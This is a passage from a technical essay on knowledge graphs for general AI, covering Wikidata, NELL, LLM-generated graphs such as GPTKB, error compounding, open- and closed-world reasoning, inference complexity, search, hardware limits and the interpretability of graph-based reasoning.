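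The noise disappears because the memory holds the facts and the bundle only points to them, but this memory takes a lot of storage. Overmann calculates that a small memory of this kind can store 769,393 pairs of concepts. It has about 4 billion possible on-off connections, based on the dimensions he gives, which works out to roughly 650 bytes per pair. A plain list could hold a pair in 8 bytes, though it would need an index for fast searches.

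Overmann's memory can also store triples. Given Texas and "capital", it would return Austin, and he argues that the search takes the same time however many triples it holds. If several triples match, it returns the answers merged into one set. His simulations show that separating them works reliably for fewer than 10 items and becomes impractical above about 12, which is fewer than the 50 that a request for all US states would return.

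His examples with colours, shapes and a six-node graph show how the operations work, and he has published code that others can test. But the examples only weakly support his larger claims. He suggests, for instance, that human working memory uses the same process because people can hold about seven items in mind, but many other mechanisms could produce a similar limit. He also calls a "minimal viable AGI" a realistic research goal that would cost less than scaling up neural networks. A useful first test would compare the speed, storage and errors of his memory and an ordinary graph database on the same million triples.

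### A dictionary for opaque machines

Drexler would let machines choose the nodes and hope that people can read them. *A better open-source human-legible world-model* instead proposes that funders pay for a public knowledge graph with clear labels, to help people interpret the world-model of a future general intelligence. The paper assumes that the machine will learn this world-model itself, as a giant structure with no labels. A separate tool would match entries in the public graph to variables inside the machine.

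For example, the tool might match the entry for Texas to several of the features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and some of those features might match other entries too. According to the proposal, such fuzzy matches are to be expected and are still helpful. Researchers could then check whether the features for Texas influence those for Austin, as the public graph would suggest, and investigate where the features and the graph differ.

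In *Let's buy out Cyc, for use in AGI interpretability systems?*, the same writer had earlier suggested paying Cycorp to make Cyc open source for this purpose. The writer agrees that Cyc is not on the path to general intelligence, but it doesn't have to be intelligent to serve as a reference work. This may be the best remaining use for Cyc's millions of hand-written statements.

The need for such a dictionary has shrunk, though. Anthropic's researchers labelled their features without one, and a language model could now draft most of the entries. A fixed, public set of labels would still help researchers compare one machine with another. It would help least with concepts that people have never named, even though those most need explaining. A match can also mislead, because a feature that fits the entry for "honest" might represent "seems honest to people", and researchers couldn't tell the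 two apart until a situation arose in which they differed.

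## Who builds the graph and keeps it right

People or programs have to write a knowledge graph and keep it up to date, whether it is a public graph with clear labels or a machine's own memory. Cycorp's staff wrote about 30 million statements at roughly $7 each. Other projects have tried less expensive sources, including volunteers, programs that read the web, and language models. Several of their graphs are far bigger than Cyc, but they have been harder to keep accurate than to expand.

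### Volunteers

Wikidata has about 120 million items. OpenLink Software's *Announcing Wikidata Truthy Release 2025-11* (2025) counts 8.08 billion triples in Wikidata, with 12,783 kinds of link. In May 2025 Wikidata had about 25,000 recent contributors, one for every 4,700 items, so most items can't be getting much human attention.

Its coverage is also lopsided. About a third of the items describe scholarly articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026). In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikidata, moved these into a separate graph for searching because the query software couldn't handle the whole graph at once. That software has had no major update since 2015, when Amazon hired its developers, and the foundation plans to replace it by summer 2027. Bluerasberry, who works on one of the affected tools, adds that Wikidata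 turned away new users and partner institutions for ten years because it lacked capacity. If so, a lack of capacity can stop a graph from growing even when plenty of people want to contribute.

Wikidata's accuracy is hard to capture in one number. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) looked for bad statements using three signs: editors had permanently removed them, editors had marked them as deprecated, or they broke one of Wikidata's own rules. It found duplicate items, missing triples and entities of the wrong type. The first two signs depend on an editor noticing the mistake, so they work worst on items that are rarely read.

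Wikidata mostly covers named things. ConceptNet covers common sense, for example that people use knives for cutting. It grew out of a website where volunteers typed in everyday facts. But most common sense is so obvious that neither volunteers nor Cyc's staff would think to type it in.

### NELL and the persistent cookies

In January 2010 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program meant to read the web day and night, forever. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe its first 67 days. In outline, it worked like this:

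1. People supplied 123 categories, such as city, and 55 relations, such as "plays for", with 10 to 15 examples of each.
2. One component looked for phrases that often occur with the known examples. "Mayor of X" occurs with many cities, so it became a pattern for finding more.
3. The component gave a candidate that c patterns had found a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. Three patterns give 0.875 and four give 0.938.
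4. NELL promoted a candidate to a belief if one component put it above 0.9 or if several components proposed it, unless it already belonged to a conflicting category.
5. The new beliefs became examples for the next round, about a day later.

NELL collected 242,453 beliefs this way. The table shows the share that human judges found correct, based on samples of 100 beliefs for the total and 25 for each category.

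| Rounds | Beliefs added | All correct | Cities correct | Card games correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 92% | 40% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 80% | 20% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 96% | 0% |

Some of the decline was inevitable, because NELL found the easy facts first. But its learning process also introduced errors. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods, and from this it learned the pattern "X are enabled in", presumably from pages about web browsers. The pattern then produced "persistent cookies" as a candidate baked good. A component that classified phrases by their form also accepted the candidate, because it ends in "cookies", and NELL added it to the knowledge base. This version of NELL never removed a fact once it had been added.

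Later versions of NELL could withdraw beliefs, and when the team compared versions from different years, the newer ones read more accurately. By July 2017 NELL had about 117 million candidate beliefs but held only 3.8 million with high confidence. It also relied heavily on people, who sent it 85,088 corrections in roughly its first five years. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of the field, reports that people occasionally stepped in to stop it drifting, and *NELL2RDF* (2018) mentions old errors in NELL's index that had no automatic process to remove them. Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Over 95% of NELL's most confident beliefs about rivers were correct, compared with well under 50% of those about countries' capitals.

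The gaps were even more serious than the errors. *A Probabilistic Generative Grammar for Semantic Parsing* (2016) used a snapshot of NELL with 1.79 million concepts and 2.2 million beliefs. Only 131,365 of those beliefs were relations between two things, about one for every 14 concepts. Such a graph may well classify Dallas as a city, but it will rarely have the two links needed to connect it to Austin.

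### Graphs written by language models

Language models can extract triples from far more varied sentences than NELL's patterns could. *AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) ran a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, over more than 50 million documents. The model extracted relations among things and events, then wrote at least three general phrases for each node and relation to serve as a schema. The largest graph has 937 million nodes and 5.96 billion links, but 4.18 billion of those links only connect a node or relation to a general phrase, which leaves about 1.8 billion that record facts.

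Another language model compared samples of the triples with the original text and found more than 95% of them correct. This measures faithfulness to the text, so if a web page claims that Houston is the capital of Texas, a triple repeating that claim counts as correct. Bai and colleagues also tested how much information survives, and a graph of things alone lost much of what the text contained. On questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 scored 46% with no text, 65% with the triples about things, 93% with events added, and 99% with the full passage.

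The GPTKB project uses no documents. It asks a language model for facts about one person, the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about every name in the answers, and so on. A language model checked samples of the triples against web searches, and the table gives its verdicts. The sources are *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026).

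| Edition | Model | Triples | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 31% | 7% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| 2026 | mainly GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 92.8% | 0.5% |

Most of the remaining triples in the 2024 edition were plausible but unconfirmed. Human judges checked 200 triples from the 2026 edition and found 94.5% true and 2% false.

The 2026 edition took 70 days and cost $6,992, or about a dollar for every 5,500 triples. Its main advance is telling apart things with the same name. Earlier editions treated Munich the city and *Munich* the film as one node, while the new one gives each node a short description. These descriptions explain a good part of the improvement in the table. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of true triples fell from 92.8% to 80% when the judge didn't see the description. The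 descriptions are part of the graph, so they should count, but the gain over 2025 in the facts themselves may be much smaller than it looks.

### How errors multiply

If each link is right with probability 0.9 and errors are independent, then a chain of five links is right with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The same calculation for other graphs gives:

| Accuracy of each link | Two links | Five links |
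|---|---|---|
| 57% (NELL, rounds 45–66) | 32% | 6% |
| 74% (NELL, first 67 days) | 55% | 22% |
| 94.5% (GPTKB, 2026) | 89% | 75% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% |

Companies set high standards for the accuracy of knowledge graphs. According to *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT* (2023), Google never put its Knowledge Vault into production partly because it fell short of 99% accuracy. Chains of "is a" links need particular care, because everything below a wrong link inherits the mistake. In GPTKB's 2024 edition, a language model accepted only 64% of the links between a class and its parent class. At that rate, a chain of five links would be entirely correct about 11% of the time.

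Real errors are rarely independent and tend to cluster, for example when one bad web page supplies a whole group of links. Clustering makes long chains more reliable than they would be if errors were independent. If the five links in a chain were always right or wrong together, the chain would be right 90% of the time instead of 59%. If errors were spread out so that no chain contained more than one, the figure would be 50%.

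Cross-checking is much weaker when the sources aren't independent. Two sources that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong about the same fact only 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if one copied the other. NELL's two components agreed about persistent cookies because the same word led both to the same error.

Average accuracy also doesn't show that some links matter more than others. If the graph has Houston as the capital of Texas, the machine will answer the Dallas question wrongly, along with the same question about every other city in Texas. A machine that looks for surprising facts will also find a disproportionate number of errors. If it searches for states with two current capitals, every result will be a mistake. *Efficient Inference and Learning in a Large Knowledge Base* (2014), which works with NELL's beliefs, therefore prefers "soft" rules,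 whose conclusions carry a weight, to rules that always hold.

### What a missing link means

Missing links compound in the same way. If a graph has 80% of the links it should have, and the gaps are independent, it will have every link in a five-link chain only 33% of the time.

When a link is missing from the graph, the fact may be false, or nobody may have recorded it. A program that makes the closed-world assumption treats the fact as false. Suppose the graph lists no capital for Texas and has a rule that a region without a capital is not a state. The program will conclude that Texas is not a state, and then that Dallas isn't in one. An open-world program avoids this mistake by treating missing facts as unknown, but it can't answer "Which states have no city of over a million people?" because the graph could always be missing a city.

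Eggert, Deigmöller and colleagues choose the open-world assumption in *Memory Nets*, a design for machines that act in the physical world, because they want the machine to keep adding to its knowledge. That makes sense for learning, but a robot also has to act when information is missing. If its graph shows nothing in a doorway, at some point it has to treat the doorway as clear.

The best solution is to record which parts of the graph are complete. If somebody marks the list of state capitals as complete, a program can conclude that Houston isn't a state capital, while still treating other missing facts as unknown. Wikidata editors can also enter "no value", for instance when a person is known to have had no children. But this takes extra work, since somebody has to establish that there is nothing to record.

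A gap in a graph written by a language model is even less informative, because the model may just have stopped listing facts. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 typically gave 47 triples for each thing they asked about, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano gave 8.

### When astronomers redefined "planet"

Sometimes the kinds of node have to change as well as the facts. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union decided that a planet in the Solar System must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto hasn't done the last of these, so it became a dwarf planet. A graph from 2005 would need at least these changes:

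| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of node | planet, asteroid | planet, asteroid, dwarf planet |
| Kinds of link | nothing about cleared orbits | "has cleared its orbit" |
| Pluto | is a planet | is a dwarf planet |
| Ceres | is an asteroid | is also a dwarf planet |
| Planets in the Solar System | 9 | 8 |
| Outermost planet | Pluto | Neptune |

This is easy to get wrong. The name "dwarf planet" suggests adding the link (dwarf planet, is a, planet), but then Pluto, Ceres and Eris would all be classed as planets, raising the count to 11. Turning the new definition into the rule "every planet orbits the Sun" would also be a mistake, because it would exclude the planets of other stars, which the definition doesn't cover.

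In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto. Storing the old and new definitions in separate contexts, as in Cyc, would record this better than putting an end date on (Pluto, is a, planet), as Zep does with an old address when somebody moves house. An end date would suggest that Pluto itself had changed. Separate contexts would also let the machine understand a book from 1990 that mentions nine planets.

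A consistency check wouldn't detect the need for any of these changes, because the old graph doesn't contradict itself. Wikidata's editors would hear about the change in the news. The early NELL would have kept Pluto listed as a planet, and even later versions proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida" as planets. GPTKB would have to be regenerated with a newer model, which would have been trained on texts that use both definitions.

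### Inventing new kinds of node

People came up with "dwarf planet". There is less evidence that a machine can invent a useful category like this for its own graph.

NELL came closest with a component that looked for common relations between its existing categories. For example, it collected sentences that mention both a drug and a disease, grouped the similar ones, and proposed each group as a relation. After a final check by people, NELL gained 62 new relations. One of them recorded which clothes go together, and NELL found thousands of examples of it. The new relations were useful, but they linked categories that people had defined.

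Bai and colleagues let a language model write the whole schema, and their largest graph has 31 million general concepts. They tested the method by measuring what share of human-made categories it recovered, which was usually more than 80%. That is good evidence that a model can replace people who write ordinary schemas. But the test counts only categories that people had already made, so a new category would not raise the score, however good it was.

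GPTKB shows that automatic schemas can end up with too many kinds of link. Its 2026 edition has 207,633, 16 times as many as Wikidata, in a much smaller graph. One of them, "distanceToDresden", records that Chemnitz is 75 km away, but a program looking for distances to Leipzig can't use it.

Convincing evidence would be a category that no person had proposed and that let the machine replace many separate facts with one rule or predict something new. None of these projects reports such a category. Today's best language models may be able to invent one, since GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation for games, but that ability would come from the model, not the graph.

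### What the graph adds to the model

If a language model writes the graph, it is fair to ask what the graph contains that the model lacked. For a graph drawn only from the model's weights, information theory gives a strict answer:

I(world; graph) ≤ I(world; model)

Here I is the amount of information one thing carries about another. If the prompts and the program add no facts, the graph can't contain more information about the world than the model did. An estimated 36.8% of the things in GPTKB's 2026 edition are missing from Wikidata, so they could be useful to Wikidata's volunteers, but GPT-5.1 already contained them. Hu and colleagues describe the graph as an approximation of the model's beliefs.

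Defenders of graphs have four good replies, though GPTKB itself benefits from only some of them.

**Sources.** A graph extracted from documents can contain facts that the model never learned, and each link can point to the page it came from. GPTKB has no such references. Its website shows how the program reached each fact, starting from Vannevar Bush, and which similar names it considered, but gives no evidence that the fact is true.

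A graph can record when each fact was true and accept corrections at any time. GPTKB could store corrections too, but the published version covers nothing after its model's training ended.

A model may answer the same question differently each time. Storing the answers from one run in a graph keeps them stable, but it also preserves that run's errors. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini write a graph about ancient Babylon ten times with identical settings. Only about a third of the names found in either of two runs appeared in both, although many of the others were close variants. Two other models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1, were still producing mostly invented facts when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours.

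Some errors in a graph are easy to find because its facts can be counted and compared. With names alone, GPTKB's method produced 365 members of the eurozone. The 2026 edition has 30, and the true number is 21. A single query reveals this error, which could easily go unnoticed if a model answered questions one at a time. *BeliefBank* (2021) stores a model's true-or-false answers and uses rules to correct those that conflict. If a model accepted both Austin and Houston as the capital of Texas, BeliefBank could apply the rule that a state has one capital and reject one of them. But if the model is more confident about Houston, BeliefBank may keep the wrong city, since either choice satisfies the rule.

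Checking a graph against the world is still expensive. If a person took 30 seconds to check each of GPTKB's 38.4 million triples, the job would take about 320,000 hours, or 160 years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, it would cost $6.4 million, over 900 times as much as writing the graph. Language models can do much of this checking too, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the graph.

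## How much a graph can express before inference becomes too slow

Even a complete and accurate graph is of little use to a machine that can't draw conclusions from it in time. Looking up a stored link is fast in a graph of almost any size, but deriving a fact that isn't stored can take a fraction of a second or never finish, depending largely on what the graph's language can express.

### One extra construct

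*The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) showed how abruptly inference time can rise. It compared two small languages for defining concepts. In each, a program has to decide whether one concept includes another, as "state" includes "state with a river", a task called subsumption. A program needs subsumption to place a new concept in a hierarchy of "is a" links, which determines what the concept inherits.

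The smaller language has three constructs. AND joins conditions, (ALL city large) describes something whose cities are all large, and (SOME river) describes something with at least one river. Here are two concepts, the first more general than the second:

```
(AND state (ALL city large))

(AND state (SOME river) (ALL city (AND large rich)))
```

To check whether the first concept includes the second, the program looks in the second for a match to each part of the first. Both contain "state". Both have a condition on cities, so the program compares those conditions in the same way and finds "large" in each. Every part of the first concept has a match, so it includes the second. Brachman and Levesque prove that this method is always right, provided the program first removes nested ANDs and merges conditions on the same relation. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the concepts'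 length, so two concepts with 50 parts each need about 2,500.

The larger language adds only RESTR, which narrows a relation to some of its targets. For example, (RESTR child male) means "son", and (RESTR city coastal) means "coastal city". This looks harmless, but it allows concepts like this one:

```
(AND state
     (ALL (RESTR city (SOME university)) large)
     (ALL (RESTR city (ALL university public)) large))
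```

If every city with a university in a state is large, and every city whose universities are all public is also large, then all the state's cities are large. A city with a university is large by the first condition. A city without one is large by the second, because it has no private universities and so its universities are trivially "all public".

Matching part by part misses this conclusion, because neither condition covers every city. The program has to split the cities into two cases and check both. If a concept raises 50 independent yes-or-no questions about each city, there are 2⁵⁰ cases, which would take 13 days to check at a billion a second. With 60 questions, it would take over 36 years. Some programs can skip most of the cases for most concepts, but no known method does so for all of them. Brachman and Levesque prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, and almost all experts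 believe that no such problem has a method that is always fast.

They call this sudden jump a "computational cliff", and it is hard to guess intuitively where it occurs. They found that the smaller language stays fast with two other additions, which together can define "a person with at least two grandchildren".

This result describes the worst case, and most concepts that people write are much easier. It matters more for a general machine that writes its own concepts and rules, because no person would steer it away from the hard ones.

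### From quadratic to undecidable

Later researchers worked out how much computation inference takes in many other languages. The table includes two of the several versions of OWL 2, W3C's web ontology language.

| Language | Something it can express | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brachman and Levesque's smaller language | a state whose cities are all large | quadratic |
| OWL 2 EL | a disease located in a part of the heart | polynomial |
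| Brachman and Levesque's larger language | a state whose coastal cities are all large | co-NP-complete |
| OWL 2 DL | a state with at least three cities that are not coastal | doubly exponential |
| KL-ONE | a person whose children's friends are exactly their neighbours' children | undecidable |

"Doubly exponential" means that the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 256 steps for n = 3, about 4 billion for n = 5, and a 309-digit number for n = 10. "Undecidable" means that no program can answer every question of this kind correctly, however long it runs.

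Schmidt-Schauß (1988), in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable*, proved this for KL-ONE, an influential system of the time. The undecidability comes from a construct that tests whether two chains of links lead to the same set of things, such as "children's friends" and "neighbours' children". If every relation had at most one target, as "capital" does, the problem would be only co-NP-complete. *Undecidability of Subsumption in NIKL* (1989) gives a similar proof for a related system. Language designers then dropped the construct in its general form. OWL 2 EL keeps a safe version, in which a chain can imply a single link. For example, an injury located in a finger, which is part of a hand, is also located in the hand.

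Nebel (1988) proved that no fast program could find every inclusion in KANDOR, although experts had thought its language was small enough to allow one. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka (1991) point out that these early results also leave out named definitions, which can make inference slow even in a tiny language. Suppose concept 1 is "a person whose children and friends are all happy", concept 2 is "a person whose children and friends all fit concept 1", and so on. Written out in full, concept 20 contains the word "happy" 2²⁰ times, or just over a million.

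OWL 2 EL avoids this problem by leaving out ALL. People use it for large medical vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, which has more than 300,000 concepts for health records. Yevgeny Kazakov and colleagues reported in 2011 that their program, ELK, could sort the whole vocabulary into a hierarchy in as little as 5 seconds.

Hyperon is at the other extreme. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes MeTTa as Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation. No program can work out in every case whether such a computation will finish, so Hyperon's designers can't rely on the language to keep reasoning fast and have to control the search instead.

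### 312.5 million paths

If 50 links or rules apply at every step, the number of possible paths multiplies by 50 each time:

| Steps | Paths | Time at a million paths per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 0.0025 seconds |
| 5 | 312.5 million | about 5 minutes |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | over 4 hours |
| 10 | 98 million billion | about 3,100 years |

A faster computer helps surprisingly little. One that is 50 times faster can search one more step in the same time.

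Some searches avoid this growth. To find every place that contains Dallas, a program can mark each node it reaches and skip it if it comes up again, so it follows each link at most once. This works because Texas is the same node whichever path led to it. When each step builds a new statement, such as what Ann would conclude if she learned something new, different paths can lead to different statements, so the program can merge far fewer of them.

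Soar can have a similar problem in matching a single rule. If a rule mentions three employees but has few conditions that connect them, 26 employees give 26³ = 17,576 combinations, and doubling the number of employees multiplies the combinations by eight. *CORGI* (2025) tests this with a small set of employees, projects and departments, copied repeatedly. The standard matching method slowed down badly in both Soar and an older system, OPS5. The paper presents an alternative method, also called CORGI, with a guarantee that the time to find a match grows no faster than the square of the amount of data. The test was designed to expose the standard method's weakness and covers only one round of matching, so it doesn't show how often a working agent would run into the problem.

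### Weaker languages and unfinished searches

One way to keep reasoning fast is to use a weaker language, and SNOMED CT shows how well this can work. But a weaker language can't express some facts. OWL 2 EL has no "or" and can't count. It can't define "a patient who takes at least three drugs" or "a patient all of whose tests were negative". Doctors need to reason about such patients, and a general machine would also have to handle exceptions and other people's beliefs. A weak language therefore suits part of a machine's knowledge better than the whole. Cyc takes a similar approach with its specialised reasoners, each of which is fast on a narrow class of problems.

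Another way is to keep the rich language and let the program miss some conclusions, either by stopping at a time limit or by never attempting certain kinds of inference. NARS is designed to work this way. But when such a program finds no answer, one may still exist. For example, if it stops before it has considered every drug a patient takes, it may report no dangerous interaction when there is one.

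*Subsumption in CLASSIC* points out that designers also struggle to explain to users exactly which conclusions an incomplete program will draw. Some researchers responded by weakening the logic, using four truth values instead of two. A program then no longer assumes that each city either has a university or doesn't, so it doesn't have to work through the two cases separately. Users get a precise account of what the program will conclude, but it can no longer conclude that the state with the two conditions on its cities has only large cities.

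### Neural networks that choose the next step

A neural network can also learn which steps look promising. Suppose the network rates every possible next step and the program keeps only the three best paths after each round. The network rates 50 steps in the first round and 150 in each later round. Over five rounds, that makes 650 ratings, compared with 312.5 million paths to check without the network. If each rating takes 10 milliseconds, the search takes 6.5 seconds instead of 5 minutes. But for two steps, the ratings take 2 seconds and checking every path takes 0.0025 seconds, so a short question like the one about Dallas is faster to answer without the network.

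The program can also discard the right path. If that path has a 95% chance of surviving each round, it has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving all five.

The best evidence for this approach comes from mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry uses a program that applies geometric rules until it can derive nothing more. If it hasn't reached the goal, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the program tries again. In 2024, the program solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems by itself and 25 with the language model's suggestions. In 2025, AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 such problems, compared with 27 for the original.

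AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, handles other kinds of mathematics. A neural network proposes steps in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, but some took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. The checker removes the main risk of using a network, because a bad suggestion can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

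This safeguard is weaker for everyday knowledge, where most rules have exceptions. A mathematical proof stays valid even if the search missed other facts. But if the network causes a program to miss the fact that Nebraska's legislature has one chamber, the program will apply the general rule and conclude that it has two, and each step will pass the check. Strong results on olympiad problems therefore don't show that guided inference would be reliable over a graph like Cyc's.

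### Scattered memory

Graphs also suit today's computers less well than neural networks do. The records for Dallas, for Texas and for Austin may be far apart in memory, and the program has to read one to find out where the next one is. Each unpredictable read takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, during which a processor could do hundreds of calculations.

Neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the numbers needed for each step are known in advance. Multiplying two tables with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications and uses each number 4,096 times. A data-centre graphics processor that does a million billion operations a second finishes in about 0.14 milliseconds. In that time, a program that waits for each memory read can follow about 1,400 graph links.

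The comparison slightly understates how fast a program can traverse a graph, because the program can follow thousands of separate paths at once and wait for many reads together. But this doesn't speed up a long chain in which each step depends on the last.

Hyperon's developers describe the same problem. Goertzel recalls in *OpenCog Hyperon* that the old OpenCog lagged furthest behind neural-network software when that software ran on graphics processors. André Senna, who leads work on a version of the Atomspace spread over several machines, explains that databases save time by caching data that a program has used recently or that is stored near data in use. In an Atomspace, recent use and nearby storage are poor predictors of what the program will need next, so these methods perform badly. His team instead lets programs specify patterns for what to cache. They tried a prototype with 300 million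 atoms on five servers and called the response times encouraging, but gave no figures.

The team also planned a pattern-matching chip with a built-in Atomspace. Special hardware could help a great deal, but it would have to compete with graphics processors, which improve every year because so many people buy them.

### MORK and the speed of MeTTa

Early versions of MeTTa were very slow even on simple tasks. In *Mettamorph speedup*, patham9 (2023) timed a program that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to 30. On an ordinary laptop processor, it took 3.9 seconds in the MeTTa interpreter, or about 0.13 seconds per multiplication. Translated into Scheme, an established programming language, it took 0.017 seconds, about 228 times faster, so the interpreter caused most of the delay. But according to Hyperon's forum, the translator covers only part of MeTTa, so some of the speed came from leaving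 out features.

Adam Vandervorst notes that when one MeTTa query passes its results to another, the second runs separately for each result unless the two are compiled together. If the first query returns 10,000 cities, the second runs 10,000 times.

MORK is the engine meant to fix this. It stores expressions in a tree, where those with the same beginning share a branch. The 50 facts about state capitals all start with "capital", so MORK stores that word once. A search for `(capital Texas $c)` follows the branches for "capital" and "Texas". A search for `(capital $s Austin)` is harder in such a tree, because the unknown comes before the known part and the program may have to look down all 50 branches.

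According to *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, MORK could make important tasks thousands to millions of times faster. Its goals include handling over a billion atoms on one powerful workstation and running nearly twice as fast with twice as many processor cores. The page presents these as aims and includes no measurements.

The gains claimed so far are much smaller. In MEXC's *Tasks that once would have taken millions of years can become feasible* (2025), Igor Malovytsia, who works on MORK, says that rewriting the critical part in Rust made it about six times faster, and that MORK is at least three times faster than its competitors. He doesn't name the competitors or the test, and he says the language for working with MORK is still quite limited. The ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's SingularityNET, announced in November 2025 that Hyperon was already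 fast on "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks" and that improvements for denser work were still to come.

An established logic system offers a better model for reporting speed. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) describes loading a graph of 11.8 million triples into two engines. XSB, a version of Prolog, loaded about 137,000 facts per second with seven indexes for finding them. ErgoAI, which offers a richer language, loaded about 59,000 per second. At those rates, loading the 8.08 billion triples in Wikidata would take about 16 hours in XSB and 38 hours in ErgoAI. Loading is much easier than inference, but other people can compare their own systems with these figures. Running MORK and XSB on the same graph, with the same multi-step questions, would help settle whether Hyperon's new engine removes the old bottleneck.

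### A fixed amount of computation per word

A language model doesn't cause long delays at each step because the computation for each word or part of a word it writes is limited in advance. It does roughly two operations per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion, plus some more if the prompt is long. The computation is about the same whether the next word names the capital of Texas or answers a logical puzzle with 2⁵⁰ cases.

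The model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning before it answers. A thousand words of reasoning allow about a thousand times as much computation as one word, which is enough for many problems that it can't solve in one word. But it still can't check 2⁵⁰ cases one by one, so on the hardest puzzles it has to find a shortcut or guess.

Brachman and Levesque's result gives language models no special advantage, because the difficulty lies in the question and applies equally to a graph, a neural network or a person. But the machines fail in different ways. A logic program that runs out of time can report that it hasn't finished, and any answer it does give follows from its facts and rules. A language model nearly always produces an answer on time, but nothing in its design guarantees that the answer is right. A quick answer that is usually right may be the better choice in a conversation,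 but for a drug interaction it would be safer to have the model propose an answer and a slower program check it. The check only works if somebody has already written down the relevant facts and exceptions.

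## Whether people can read and predict a machine from its graph

Before acting on a machine's answer, a doctor or an engineer may want to know how the machine reached it. A graph seems ideal for this. Each belief is a separate record that can carry its source, and a program can list the records it used to reach a conclusion. For the Dallas question, the list might look like this:

1. Dallas is located in Texas. (Source: an atlas)
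2. Texas is a US state. (Source: an encyclopedia)
3. The capital of Texas is Austin. (Source: the state government's website)
4. Therefore, the capital of the state that contains Dallas is Austin. (From 1, 2 and 3)

If the answer is wrong, the mistake must be in one of the first three lines or in the step that joins them. The list is short even if the graph has a billion links, because the answer depends on only three. By contrast, a standard language model with 8 billion weights uses nearly all of them for every word it produces.

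Language models can also explain their answers, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it got the answer. It gave the correct sum, 95, and described the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1. Internally, one group of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. A logic program's list is much better evidence of how it reached its answer, because the program builds the list from the steps it ran.

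This is the best argument for graphs, but it applies fully only to a machine that does all its reasoning on the graph. In OmegaClaw, a language model determines when to query the graph and what to do with the result, so a list like this covers only part of the reasoning. The reader also has to know how the machine interprets each line.

### What a link means

Early designers of semantic networks often left unclear what their nodes and links meant. *What's in a Link* (Woods, 1975) describes a node with two links, one to "telephone" and one to "black". The node could stand for the idea of a black telephone or for the claim that telephones are black. If it stands for the claim, the drawing doesn't show whether the claim covers all telephones or only some.

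Links that look alike can also need different treatment. Suppose the node for John has a "height" link to "6 feet" and a "hit" link to Mary. The first gives the value of one of John's attributes, while the second records something he did. A program that interprets every link as "the X of John is Y" would handle his height correctly but misread the other link as "the hit of John is Mary". People distinguish the two cases without noticing, but Woods insists that the designer specify how the machine will do so.

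In Woods's example "The dog that bit the man had rabies," the bite identifies the dog and the rabies is the new information. In "The dog that had rabies bit the man," these roles are reversed. A simple network loses this difference because it stores the same two facts about the dog for both sentences. Woods suggests adding a link from each node to a description of what the node stands for, which keeps that description separate from facts added later.

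Modern graph languages solve part of this problem. The OWL 2 standards define mathematically what a subclass link means, so two correct programs can't disagree about what follows from it. They don't define "capital" or "located in", which whoever builds each graph has to explain some other way. Woods later pointed out in *Meaning and Links* (2007) that the same issues affect tables, records and the objects in computer programs, so they aren't specific to graphs.

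Woods thought that knowing the meaning of "snow is white" requires a procedure for deciding whether the sentence is true. If he was right, people can't learn what a link in a machine's graph means from the graph alone. They also need to know what the machine's programs do with the link.

### The Dallas graph without its names

Drew McDermott made this complaint more rudely in 1976. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he criticises researchers who name the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He says they should call it "G0034" and see whether they can still convince anyone that it understands something. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and Ireson-Paine's summary of his paper lists "is a" as one of them.

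The essay *Truly Part of You* applies the test to a network's content, and warns that if you delete the English names, "they don't grow back". Here is the Dallas graph with every name replaced, next to a second set of facts that fits it equally well:

| Renamed | Original | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| (G1, R1, G2) | (Dallas, located in, Texas) | (*Hamlet*, written by, Shakespeare) |
| (G2, R2, G3) | (Texas, capital, Austin) | (Shakespeare, born in, Stratford) |
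| (G2, R3, G4) | (Texas, is a, US state) | (Shakespeare, is a, playwright) |

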